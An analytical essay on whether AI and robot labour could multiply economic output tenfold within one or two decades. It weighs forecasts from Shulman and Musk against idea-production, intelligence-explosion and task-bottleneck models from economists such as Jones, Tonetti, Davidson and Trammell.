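The independent researcher Carl Shulman makes the boldest case for fast growth from machine labour, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He argues that when a country's population doubles and it has had time to build the extra homes and factories, its output roughly doubles too. If AI and robots can do everything people do, the same should hold when their number doubles, and factories can make them much faster than people can raise and educate children.

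Growth would then depend on how long the machine economy takes to build a copy of itself. Some living things copy themselves in days. According to the podcast's summary of his argument, it could be conservative to estimate that machines would do so every few months.

A tenfold rise in living standards in ten years requires output to double every three years. Once the machine economy made up most of the economy, it could copy itself many times more slowly than the podcast suggests and still produce the growth in the high forecasts.

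The comparison with living things shows that fast copying is physically possible, but it is weaker evidence about when industry could do it. A bacterium makes all its own parts from simple chemicals, while a robot needs chips, motors and batteries from many factories, some of which take years to build. To double the number of robots, firms would eventually have to double these factories, as well as the mines and power stations that supply them. Shulman answers that the robots would do this building, so the workforce would grow as the amount of work increased.

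Shulman also argues that computers haven't sped up growth already because, until recently, they could do only a small part of the world's work, and extra computation adds little value unless other inputs increase too. Doubling the amount of computing has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. He estimates that one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, performs about as much computation as a human brain. In a world of 8 billion people, adding 10 million of these chips a year would increase the total computation done by brains and chips by only about 0.1 percent. Slow growth today is therefore only weak evidence against his forecast.

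Energy would eventually limit growth, but that limit is far off. Shulman calculates that capturing 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth would supply about a million watts per person, compared with a few thousand today. If robots were as efficient as the human body, that could power 10,000 human-sized robots for each person. A hundredfold rise in energy use would require less power than this. The high forecasts are therefore physically possible, but it is harder to know whether anyone can build the equipment in 10 or 20 years. Shulman expects construction to be fastest in places that choose to allow it, as Dubai and parts of China have done.

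### A billion humanoid robots

Musk told G20 ministers to expect a billion humanoid robots within ten years, a forecast that relies on the same mechanism. InternetUA reports that he expects robots to take longer than software because they need supply chains and materials. He said that a robot's usefulness is the product of its software, its AI chip and the dexterity of its hands, which are all improving exponentially, and that robots would then start to make other robots.

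If each robot does the work of five people, as Musk predicted, a billion of them would add the equivalent of 5 billion workers to a world labour force of about 3.7 billion, raising it to 8.7 billion, or 2.35 times its current size. If factories, offices, vehicles and other equipment grew in the same proportion, output would grow by the same factor. If they didn't grow, and labour has a weight of 60 percent in production, output would multiply by about 1.7.

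This is equivalent to 5 to 9 percent growth a year for ten years, which would be extraordinary for the world economy but well short of the tenfold rise Musk expects. Adding the 20 to 30 percent he expects from AI software, and ten more years of ordinary 3 percent growth, brings the multiple to between 2.7 and 4.1. Multiplying output by ten through robots alone would take nearly 7 billion of them, along with ten times as much of everything they work with.

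Musk's numbers come closer to tenfold if each robot does the work of five American workers rather than five average ones. An American worker produces about six times as much as the world average, so adding the equivalent of five billion American workers would bring world output to around nine times its present level.

But American workers produce so much partly because they have a lot of capital to work with. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures of $70 trillion in capital and 165 million workers imply about $420,000 per worker. Providing the same amount for 5 billion worker-equivalents would cost about $2,100 trillion, or about 20 years of current world output. Robots might need less capital, since they don't need offices and can work at night, but they would have to need far less for the total to be affordable.

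The robots themselves would be comparatively cheap. Musk guessed that they would cost about $30,000 each, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts $30 Trillion From Tesla’s Robots, Calls AI ‘Supersonic Tsunami’*. A robot that replaced five workers would then cost $6,000 per worker, less than half the $15,000 limit in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. A billion robots would cost $30 trillion, which the world could afford over ten years. If his figures for price and productivity are right, the main obstacle is how quickly factories can make the robots.

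### How fast robots, chips and power can grow

Tesla's production of its Optimus humanoid robots has started slowly. In 2024 Musk hoped to produce Optimus in high volume for other companies in 2026, and he forecast 10 billion humanoid robots by 2040, according to the Bangkok Post's *Musk: 10 billion humanoid robots by 2040*. In late 2025, eWeek reported that Tesla expected to have only a few hundred of its robots by the end of that year. Musk said it was a "long way" from there to making a billion a year.

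If the world starts with 10,000 working humanoids, reaching a billion in ten years means multiplying their number by 3.2 every year, or doubling it about every seven months. Small industries sometimes grow that fast, but this one would have to sustain that rate until it was making hundreds of millions of robots a year. Nearly 70 percent of the billion would come in the final year, so a two-year delay would leave the world with only about 100 million robots in 2036, adding about 14 percent to its workforce.

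The robots also have to be dexterous enough to do the work. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote in September 2025 that "today's humanoid robots will not learn how to be dexterous", however much investors spend on training them (Fortune, 2025). Brooks was criticising the robots of 2025, not those Musk forecasts for 2036. But better software won't make up for clumsy hands in jobs that consist of handling things, so a gain in one of the three improvements that Musk multiplies together can't fully make up for a lack of another.

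AI chip production is growing more steadily, by 40 to 50 percent a year according to Musk. Starting from Shulman's illustrative figure of 10 million H100s a year, 45 percent annual growth would provide one chip for every worker in the world in about 14 years. Because chips can run day and night, about four times the hours of a full-time employee, they could match the hours worked by the world's workforce in about ten years, if none wore out and one chip could do the work of one brain. That is fast enough for the high forecasts, at least for work that doesn't require a body.

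The electricity supply is growing more slowly. Musk told the G20 ministers that outside China it is rising by only 10 to 20 percent a year, and that by 2027 AI chips will have at least 15 gigawatts less power than they need. He probably meant power for data centres, because total electricity generation grows by only a few percent a year.

The International Energy Agency's projection for data centres falls within his range. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports the agency's November 2026 projection that, under governments' stated policies, data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, growing about 15 percent a year. The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging to limit growth.

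An H100 uses up to 700 watts, about 35 times as much as a human brain. Running enough of them day and night to match the hours of the world's workforce would take about 5,200 terawatt-hours a year, five times what the agency expects all data centres to use in 2030. If data centres' electricity supply kept growing by 15 percent a year after 2030, it would reach that level around 2042. Chips that did five times as much work for the same electricity would close the gap, and newer chips are already more efficient than the H100. The date when there is enough electricity to replace mental work therefore depends largely on how quickly chips and software become more efficient. Physical work would need more electricity for the robots and the factories that make them.

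## Automating research

Replacing workers with machines lets an economy produce more with existing technology. AI could also raise growth by doing research, which improves technology, including the chips and software that AI runs on. Better AI can then do more research. Growth accelerates if each round of this loop produces a bigger gain than the last, but the effect fades if the gains shrink. The outcome depends largely on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

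### How much research a tenfold rise would take

The standard equation for research comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. If A is the level of technology and R is the amount of research effort, technology grows each year at the rate

g = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β,

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β is above zero because people tend to find the easiest ideas first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives an example from AI. Developers improved their models by removing duplicated text from the training data, and they can't make that gain twice. A fixed number of researchers therefore produces slower and slower growth.

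In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found this pattern everywhere they looked. For instance, keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An article about their work from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2017) reports that the number of Americans in research and development had risen more than twentyfold since 1930, while their productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. The economy has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth steady.

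At 2 percent growth a year, technology improves by about 30 percent in those 13 years. The equation gives steady growth when A rises in proportion to R^(λ/β), so these figures imply

λ/β = (0.02 × 13) ÷ ln 2 = 0.375.

Ten times the research effort therefore raises technology by a factor of 10^0.375, or about 2.4. A tenfold rise in technology requires 10^(1/0.375), or about 460 times the effort. That is slightly more than two successive increases as large as the twentyfold one since 1930, and at the historical pace it would take 115 years.

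A country would have to increase research effort by 36 percent a year to multiply it by 460 in 20 years, compared with about 5.5 percent a year in the past. That increase would still be too slow if it started today, because growth takes time to respond to extra research. According to the equation, technology would be only about five times better after 20 years, even if researchers never duplicated each other's work.

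The figure of 0.375 is rough. It is calculated as if research were the only source of growth, although more schooling also contributed, and it leaves out the foreign research that American firms use. Applying it to a rise in research effort of several hundredfold also assumes that a relationship measured over decades of gradual change would still hold.

According to the OECD, economists disagree mainly about whether Bloom and his co-authors chose the right metric for what research produces. They measured percentage improvements, so a team that adds the same absolute amount every year looks less and less productive. But forecasts of tenfold growth are also about percentages, so the metric is suitable for assessing them.

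AI might avoid the "burden of knowledge", one proposed cause of the decline in research productivity. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) discusses this theory, which holds that past success makes research harder because newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything. A company can copy a trained AI researcher without educating each copy for 20 years.

### When the loop accelerates

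If AI does the research, better technology can also supply more researchers. Software that needs half as much computing power lets the same computers run twice as many of them. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows how this changes the equation. Effort becomes C × A, where C is a fixed amount of computing power and A is now the efficiency of the software, so

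g = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β).

Growth speeds up as technology improves if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Growth is steady if r equals 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Suppose a company doubles its research effort and r is 1.2. Its technology becomes 2.3 times as good, which allows 2.3 times as many AI researchers. They then make the technology another 2.7 times as good, and each later step is larger still. If r is 0.375, the first doubling improves technology by 30 percent, the next round adds 10 percent and the one after that adds 4 percent. Technology ends up about 1.5 times as good as at the start.

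For the economy as a whole, doubling the level of technology would have to raise research effort more than sixfold, so doubling the number of AI researchers would not be enough. A sixfold rise is conceivable, because better technology also makes chips cheaper and gives the economy more money to buy them.

### The argument from past accelerations

The best-known case that AI could restart such a loop is *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), written for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson argues that for most of history, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. This loop broke around 1880 because people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating soon afterwards. AI systems that can replace researchers could restart the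 loop, since higher output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

Davidson supports this with estimates of growth in total world output, which includes population growth. Growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold accelerations took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500, so a simple extrapolation puts growth of 30 percent a year only decades away. One curve that fits the data well reaches infinite output by 2047.

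The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, objects that ratios of growth rates mislead when the starting rate is close to zero. Going from 0.03 to 3 percent is a hundredfold increase, and by the same reasoning growth could next reach 300 percent. He argues that history shows growth can rise by about 3 percentage points, but that it has never risen by anything like 30.

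In reply, Davidson agreed that the ratio is sensitive to the starting point, but imagined an economist in 1600 using the same argument. Because growth had only ever risen by 0.3 percentage points, that economist would have wrongly concluded that 3 percent growth was implausible. This is a good reason not to dismiss fast growth just because it is unprecedented, but it doesn't show when fast growth will come, and the figures for ancient growth are very uncertain. Davidson's stronger argument is the mechanism, which gives a reason for growth to accelerate again.

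Davidson's conclusion was also much more modest than the high forecasts. He found growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 "plausible but far from certain", and thought stagnation was plausible too, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers.

In the spring of 2023, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated in *The Great Inflection?* what would happen once AI could do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's growth rate for at least a decade, or about 20 percent a year for output per head. Ten years at that rate would multiply output per head by 6.2, which is less than a tenfold rise. Besiroglu, who co-wrote the earlier calculation of what an AI worker could cost, put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent. Clancy, an economist, put it at 10 to 20 percent.

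Clancy's doubts came from a model in which every invention requires many tasks. Suppose each task takes 1 percent more work every year because ideas get harder to find, and machines take over 1 percent of the tasks every year. The researchers freed from those tasks only make up for the extra difficulty, and growth stays at 2 percent. A century of automation could therefore leave the growth rate unchanged, as it did in the United States. If machines took over half the tasks at once and the displaced researchers moved to the other half, research would go twice as fast. Explosive growth would require automation to speed up greatly or cover every task.

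Besiroglu replied that automation could speed up greatly, because the computing power used to train AI had been doubling every six months and a system with human abilities could take over many tasks at once. He also thought that an economy with 25 percent of tasks left to people could still produce 10 to 100 times as much. Both sides agreed that steady, gradual automation would probably not be enough for such growth, and much of their disagreement was about how fast automation would happen.

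### How close AI research is to the threshold

AI companies have since published some evidence on that pace, at least for their own research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems' share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent to more than 80 percent between January 2025 and May 2026. The share of research and development work that the systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. That is far faster than the 1 percent a year in Clancy's example, but the figures cover one company's work on AI, not invention in general.

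Chan and his co-authors, who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, conclude that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for a self-sustaining intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress would be compressed into months or less. They think newer systems are probably getting close to that threshold.

Such an explosion depends on the value of r for AI software. The loop accelerates only if doubling research effort more than doubles the level of technology. The table combines the estimates that Tadepalli collected with the American figure calculated above.

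| Field | Estimate of r | Range | Technology gain from doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, from Bloom and colleagues | 0.375 | not estimated | 1.3x |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.8x |
| AI efficiency, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 2.1x |
| Computer vision | 1.2–1.3 | 0.4–3.6 | 2.3–2.4x |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.7x |

Most estimates of r for AI are above 1, but nearly all of their ranges include values below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slows progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half of full automation.

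Tadepalli's own estimate is lower. The computing power AI needs for a given task has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, but research staff at the leading laboratories has grown almost as fast, by a factor of about 2.4. That gives an r of 1.07, barely enough for acceleration.

Tadepalli's model requires AI both to become more efficient and to take on new research tasks. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, and if it only takes on new tasks, a fixed number of computers has to cover more and more work. Progress on new tasks looks fast enough, with a return of 3.45 where 1 is needed, but that estimate is also very uncertain.

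Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not a probability. An explosion happened in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency gains, and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of those gains differ by a factor of about ten, so we can't tell from the historical data whether AI research will lead to an explosion.

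### From better AI to better technology

Even very fast progress in AI would raise living standards only if it led to improvements outside AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. World research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, but they estimate that the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once AI does about as much thinking as people do, total research effort will start growing at close to AI's rate.

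If AI's thinking counted fully as research effort, effort would grow faster than the idea equation requires. Effort has to grow by 36 percent a year to sustain 12.2 percent growth in technology, and the efficiency gains Tadepalli estimates would alone multiply the number of AI researchers by 2.5 every year.

At the long-run American growth rate, output per person multiplies by 6.6 in 100 years. A century of ordinary progress in a decade would therefore fall short of the tenfold rise that Musk forecasts for 2036, even if every invention reached factories and households immediately. It would be much more consistent with a tenfold rise in 20 years.

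*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models AI research together with the rest of the economy. In the model, advances in one field help research in others, and higher output funds more research. Together these effects can overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and just 5 percent of research elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, where modeled output heads towards infinity.

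Real output won't become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone working on such models believes their main quantities will become infinite either. Something left out of the equations must slow growth before the singularity. The simulation therefore shows that modest automation outside software could be enough to start very fast growth, but it doesn't show how far that growth would go.

### Experiments take time

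Ord thinks the most neglected part of these models is the time each round of the loop takes. He describes an old example in which AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. On the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. If a round can never take less than three months, growth settles at four doublings a year, which is a sixteenfold increase. A minimum time per round would therefore rule out infinite growth but still allow an enormous improvement in AI.

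Three months is a realistic figure for now because, as Chan and colleagues note, training a leading AI model can take at least that long. Computing power for experiments may also run short. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. Researchers can sometimes predict from small experiments what will work at a large scale, but nobody yet knows the limits of this method.

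Adding researchers can't always speed up research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, imagines engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. A good enough simulator would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to invent it first.

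In Trammell's model, whether research explodes therefore depends on how fast such tools improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, growth accelerates as in the standard model. If they improve more slowly, growth accelerates later or settles at a higher but steady rate. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but argues that past data on AI progress are not enough to predict when it will happen.

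Research steps take much longer outside computing. Benjamin Jones gives the example of an AI that needs a particle accelerator bigger than the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, to test its competing theories. Building one would take years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect slower gains in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive, than in mathematics and computer science. New drugs then need regulatory approval.

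As a rough illustration, suppose a new technology takes ten years to develop, half of it spent thinking and half building and testing. If AI makes the thinking instant, development still takes five years. If each technology builds on the one before, progress only doubles in speed, raising growth in living standards from about 2 to 4 percent a year. A tenfold rise in 20 years requires progress more than six times as fast as in the past, so building and testing would have to take about 19 months instead of five years.

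Unrelated inventions can be tested at the same time, so a five-year test delays their benefits but doesn't reduce the number of inventions that arrive each year. Such a delay would hardly matter over a century, but it would take up half the period of a ten-year forecast.

### What mathematics shows about production

Mathematics is a good test of how fast AI can make discoveries when nobody has to build anything. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026). The 88 hours may not include all the work, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI used a method from his unpublished research. OpenAI denies having seen that research.

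In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and its translation into a computer-checkable form to the next day. Mathematics avoids most of the delays that Trammell and Jones describe, because thousands of agents can try different approaches to such a problem at once and checking a proof needs no laboratory.

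These results show that AI can now do some of the hardest intellectual work very quickly. They are much weaker evidence of how fast output will rise. Engineers already use approximations to calculate how air flows round a wing, and neither proof makes an aeroplane cheaper to build. If AI designed a better wing, a manufacturer would still have to test it and retool its factories, and airlines would still have to replace aircraft that last for decades. New software can reach users within days, so industries whose products are mostly software should benefit first.

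Jones makes a similar point about self-driving cars. Adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster, and may even cause more traffic. For transport to become many times more productive, someone has to invent much faster vehicles, and then people have to build them and whatever they run on.

Davidson answers that incomes could rise enormously without new kinds of goods. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year. If AI allowed everyone to live like them, world output per head would rise about a hundredfold, from roughly $10,000. Much of that increase would come from poorer countries catching up, and some of what the rich buy, such as houses in the best locations, can't be made for everyone. Even so, slow experiments need not prevent a large rise in living standards, but the growth would then have to come mainly from making far more of today's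 goods and services, including those that still depend on human work.

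## How the work left to people limits growth

A house needs foundations, wiring and a roof, so if roofs became free, builders would not put up many more houses without digging more foundations and installing more wiring. Digging and wiring would then be bottleneck tasks, meaning necessary tasks that machines do not yet do and that therefore limit total output. Charles Jones calls them weak links. One of his examples, which Conversable Economist quotes, is the space shuttle Challenger. It exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals brittle, and better onboard computers would not have saved it.

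How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, e, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When a task's relative price falls by 1 percent, firms use about e percent more of it relative to other tasks. A car needs one engine and four wheels however cheap wheels become, so the elasticity between wheels and engines is zero. If e is 1 or more, output can grow without limit even if some tasks never improve, because enough of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If e is below 1, the tasks that don't improve put a ceiling on output, no matter how much of the other tasks machines do.

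### If software were free

Software is about 2 percent of the economy, and Jones said in a May 2026 lecture that unlimited free software would make Americans just 2 percent richer. His answer corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. At 0.3 the gain would be about 1 percent, and at 0.75 it would be 6 percent.

This calculation covers only the work that software already does. AI companies expect to automate much of what accountants, lawyers and engineers do, which is a far larger part of the economy. Jones and Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, also model a version of this broader automation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They assume that people earn a third of GDP from cognitive work, meaning work they could do remotely on a computer, and that machines start doing unlimited amounts of it for free. GDP then rises by a little under 20 percent if the elasticity is 0.3, and by 50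 percent if it is 0.5.

Spending meanwhile moves to whatever stays scarce. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the price of software falls by 99 percent relative to everything else. People use ten times as much software, but each unit costs a hundredth as much, so software's share of spending drops from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. An industry that doubles its output in a year adds about 2 percentage points to economic growth if it accounts for 2 percent of spending, but only 0.2 points if it accounts for 0.2 percent. Economists call this shrinking contribution to growth Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Growth comes to depend on what Jones, in the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), called "what's essential and yet hard to improve".

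Computers have followed this pattern. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that households still spend many times more on housing, transport and health care than on computers and software. This is good evidence that the elasticity between computing and other work has been below 1, but weaker evidence about AI, because until recently computers could not do most of the other work.

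### How much of the work machines would have to do

A simple model shows how much automation a tenfold rise would take. Imagine an economy in which people do every task, all tasks matter equally, and each has the same number of workers. If y is the amount of each task that gets done, total output is

Y = (average of y^((e − 1)/e))^(e/(e − 1)).

When e is below 1, the exponent on y is negative, so a task that machines do in unlimited amounts contributes zero to the average and stops holding output back. Suppose machines make a share s of the tasks free. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers as before, and output multiplies by

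M = (1 − s)^(1/(e − 1)).

If the displaced workers can't do the remaining tasks and stay idle, the multiple is smaller:

M = (1 − s)^(e/(e − 1)).

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero and machines take over half the tasks. Output doubles if all the displaced workers move to the other half, since those tasks then have twice as many workers. If none of them move, output doesn't rise at all, because it is limited by the remaining tasks and no more of those get done.

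| Elasticity | Half of tasks free, workers move | Half of tasks free, workers idle | Tasks needed for 10x, workers move | Tasks needed for 100x, workers move | Tasks needed for 10x, workers idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x | no gain | 90% | 99% | impossible |
| 0.2 | 2.4x | 1.2x | 84% | 97.5% | 99.99% |
| 0.3 | 2.7x | 1.3x | 80% | 96% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 4x | 2x | 68% | 90% | 90% |

Most of the gains from automation come when few tasks are left to automate. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, automating the first 80 percent of tasks multiplies output by ten, and automating the next 16 percent multiplies it by ten again.

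Whether workers can move to other tasks matters as much as the elasticity does. Jones and Tonetti calculate small gains for cognitive work by assuming that nobody moves. Jones makes the same assumption in the summer 2026 essay, estimating that GDP would rise by only 19 percent if AI replaced half of all economic inputs. That matches the table's figure for idle workers at an elasticity of 0.2. If all the inputs AI freed were used for the remaining tasks, output would more than double. Real economies fall between these two cases, since an accountant can become an electrician but needs years of training.

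In another respect, the model overstates the gains from automation, because automated tasks are not free at first. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm replaces workers with a machine once the machine costs no more than they do, so the switch saves almost nothing. The benefit comes later, as machines improve and people mostly don't. Automating a task in the ninth year of a ten-year forecast would therefore add little to growth by the tenth, unless the task's cost then fell very quickly.

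Some AI optimists reject low estimates of the elasticity of substitution. According to *Comment on Barnett 2025*, Barnett used a language model to classify tasks and estimated that about 34 percent could be done remotely. If AI made the remote workforce a thousand times larger, output would rise about 300-fold with an elasticity of 10, but only 1.5-fold to 3-fold with an elasticity of 0.5.

Barnett based the figure of 10 on the Covid pandemic, when a lot of in-person work suddenly went online. But the pandemic mainly showed that people could do some of the same tasks from home, not that a thousand times as many online consultations would make up for a shortage of nurses or builders. Most of the published estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite are between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates measure how easily capital can replace labour, including by automating new tasks, so the elasticity between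 tasks should be even lower.

### Seventy years of automation

In 2019, before the current AI boom, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as the latest stage of automation, with machines gradually taking over tasks in both production and research. They found that the tasks left to people could be a bottleneck that kept growth modest even when machines did nearly everything else. Growth could explode, however, if AI fully automated both production and research. The model showed that these outcomes were possible, but it didn't measure how quickly automation was happening.

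Jones and Tonetti studied American private business from 1950 to 2023, along with industries such as farming, cars and computers, using official figures on output, labour and capital. No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate, decade by decade, how far machines had taken them over. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of private business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

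The simple model fits this history well. If workers move freely, its growth rate is roughly x/(1 − e), where x is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. With x at 1.7 percent and e at 0.3, that gives 2.4 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti measured actual growth in the efficiency of labour at 2.3 percent. They also estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, total factor productivity would have grown at least 87 percent less than it did. Existing machines would have kept improving, but only on a fixed set of tasks, where improvements add less and less to productivity.

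At the same elasticity, a tenfold rise in 20 years would require machines to take over about 8 percent of the remaining tasks every year, and a tenfold rise in ten years would require about 15 percent. The 8 percent rate is more than four times the historical one. The computer industry, which automated fastest of those Jones and Tonetti studied, reached only 4.2 percent.

These measurements depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgments. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If the true pace of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, that gap would fall to 0.1 points. They call their numbers preliminary, and the estimates have changed between drafts. The gap was at least 5 points a year in the January 2026 version, and the minimum across industries was about 3 in the March version.

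They then run the model forward, with automation speeding up research and research speeding up automation. In their slow case, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, a change people would hardly notice over the next 20 years. Income per person ends up 13 percent above its old trend. The paper dates that gain to 2060, but its growth path implies about 2075.

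Growth explodes in the model if ideas, automation and investment reinforce one another strongly enough. The threshold for the strength of this feedback is 1, and the historical data give a value of 0.95. In this slow case, growth still eventually settles at 19 percent a year, but the economy takes well over a century to get near that rate.

In the fast case, every machine in the economy improves as quickly as the computer industry has, and the reinforcement measure is about 2. Growth reaches 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Jones's May lecture gave higher growth rates of 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040.

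Jones summed up these results in the lecture as growth that could explode, "but slowly". In the fast case, though, the lecture's figures imply that output per head would rise about 23-fold between 2030 and 2050, which is within the range of the high forecasts. The March paper's figures imply a rise of about 8-fold, just below that range. A tenfold rise in two decades is therefore possible even in a model built around bottlenecks.

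But the fast case starts from growth of more than 4 percent a year, about twice the current US rate. It also requires tractors, kilns and hospital equipment to improve as fast as computers do. Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes and expect the real outcome to be a mixture.

### Physical work, human company and land

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Most of these tasks require physical skill as well as judgment. Human sight, balance and grip evolved over millions of years, but our ability to do algebra has had very little time to evolve. Algebra has therefore been easier to automate than these physical skills, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

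*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) calculates how much longer it might take to automate physical work than cognitive work. It builds on economist Pascual Restrepo's model, in which computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. In Bara's example, the world's computing power grows about 22 percent a year, and machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.

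The 80-year gap comes almost entirely from the assumption that physical work takes ten million times as much computing, the top of the range implied by the estimates Bara cites. At the bottom of the range, physical work takes a hundred times as much, and the same calculation gives a gap of about 35 years. Faster growth in computing power would shorten the gap further. The example leaves out the robots' hands and motors, which may be harder to improve than their software.

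People may also pay for some services because a person provides them. In his San Francisco lecture, Jones noted that his phone can beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but chess is more popular than ever. He also said he would rather watch Lionel Messi play football than a robot. Sport and chess need not hold back growth much, because millions of people can watch the same match. Care could hold it back more, because a nanny can look after only a few children at a time.

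Carl Shulman doubts that parents would insist on human nannies. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes a robot nanny that is available day and night, has learned from caring for millions of children, and never gets lazy or abusive when the parents leave the room. He adds that if incomes are roughly equal, paying for an hour of someone else's care takes about an hour of one's own work. He thinks most people would not spend their days looking after a stranger's child to pay for a human nanny who does a worse job than the robot.

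His cost argument is convincing for round-the-clock care, which few families could afford to hire people for anyway. It is less convincing for a few hours a week, especially if people are rich from owning machines and no longer need to work. Those who prefer human service would then spend a growing share of their money on it, which would slow measured growth. In Robin Hanson's model, keeping a small share of jobs for people slowed growth only moderately, but machines replace people more easily in that model than they would under the low elasticities used here.

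Land would still be scarce if robots did all the work, because AI can't make more of it. Suppose land and other natural resources have a weight of 10 percent in production, as in Korinek and Suh's example, and every other input becomes unlimited. Output could then rise at most tenfold if the elasticity of substitution between natural resources and other inputs is 0.5, and at most 2.7-fold if it is 0.3.

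Those ceilings assume that nobody finds ways to get more out of the same land, but people build taller buildings and breed better crops. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, American farms increased their output per unit of labour and capital by 3.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2021, or about tenfold in all. Land is therefore more likely to limit particular things, such as houses in popular places, than to prevent a tenfold rise, though it is a bigger obstacle to a hundredfold rise.

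### Whether automation can outrun the bottlenecks

If machines did every task, human work would no longer limit growth, which would depend on how fast machines could be built. Jones accepts this, and disagrees with the people who make the high forecasts mostly about timing. He argues that growth won't speed up much until AI has automated "the vast majority of the weak links". In his May lecture he said that AI will probably change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

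A tenfold rise in output doesn't strictly require full automation, either. A permanent bottleneck limits output, but the limit could be far higher than that. Suppose people must always do 5 percent of the tasks they do today, and machines do the rest in unlimited amounts. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output rises only 3.6-fold if displaced workers stay idle but 72-fold if they all move to the remaining tasks. Growth then slows to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

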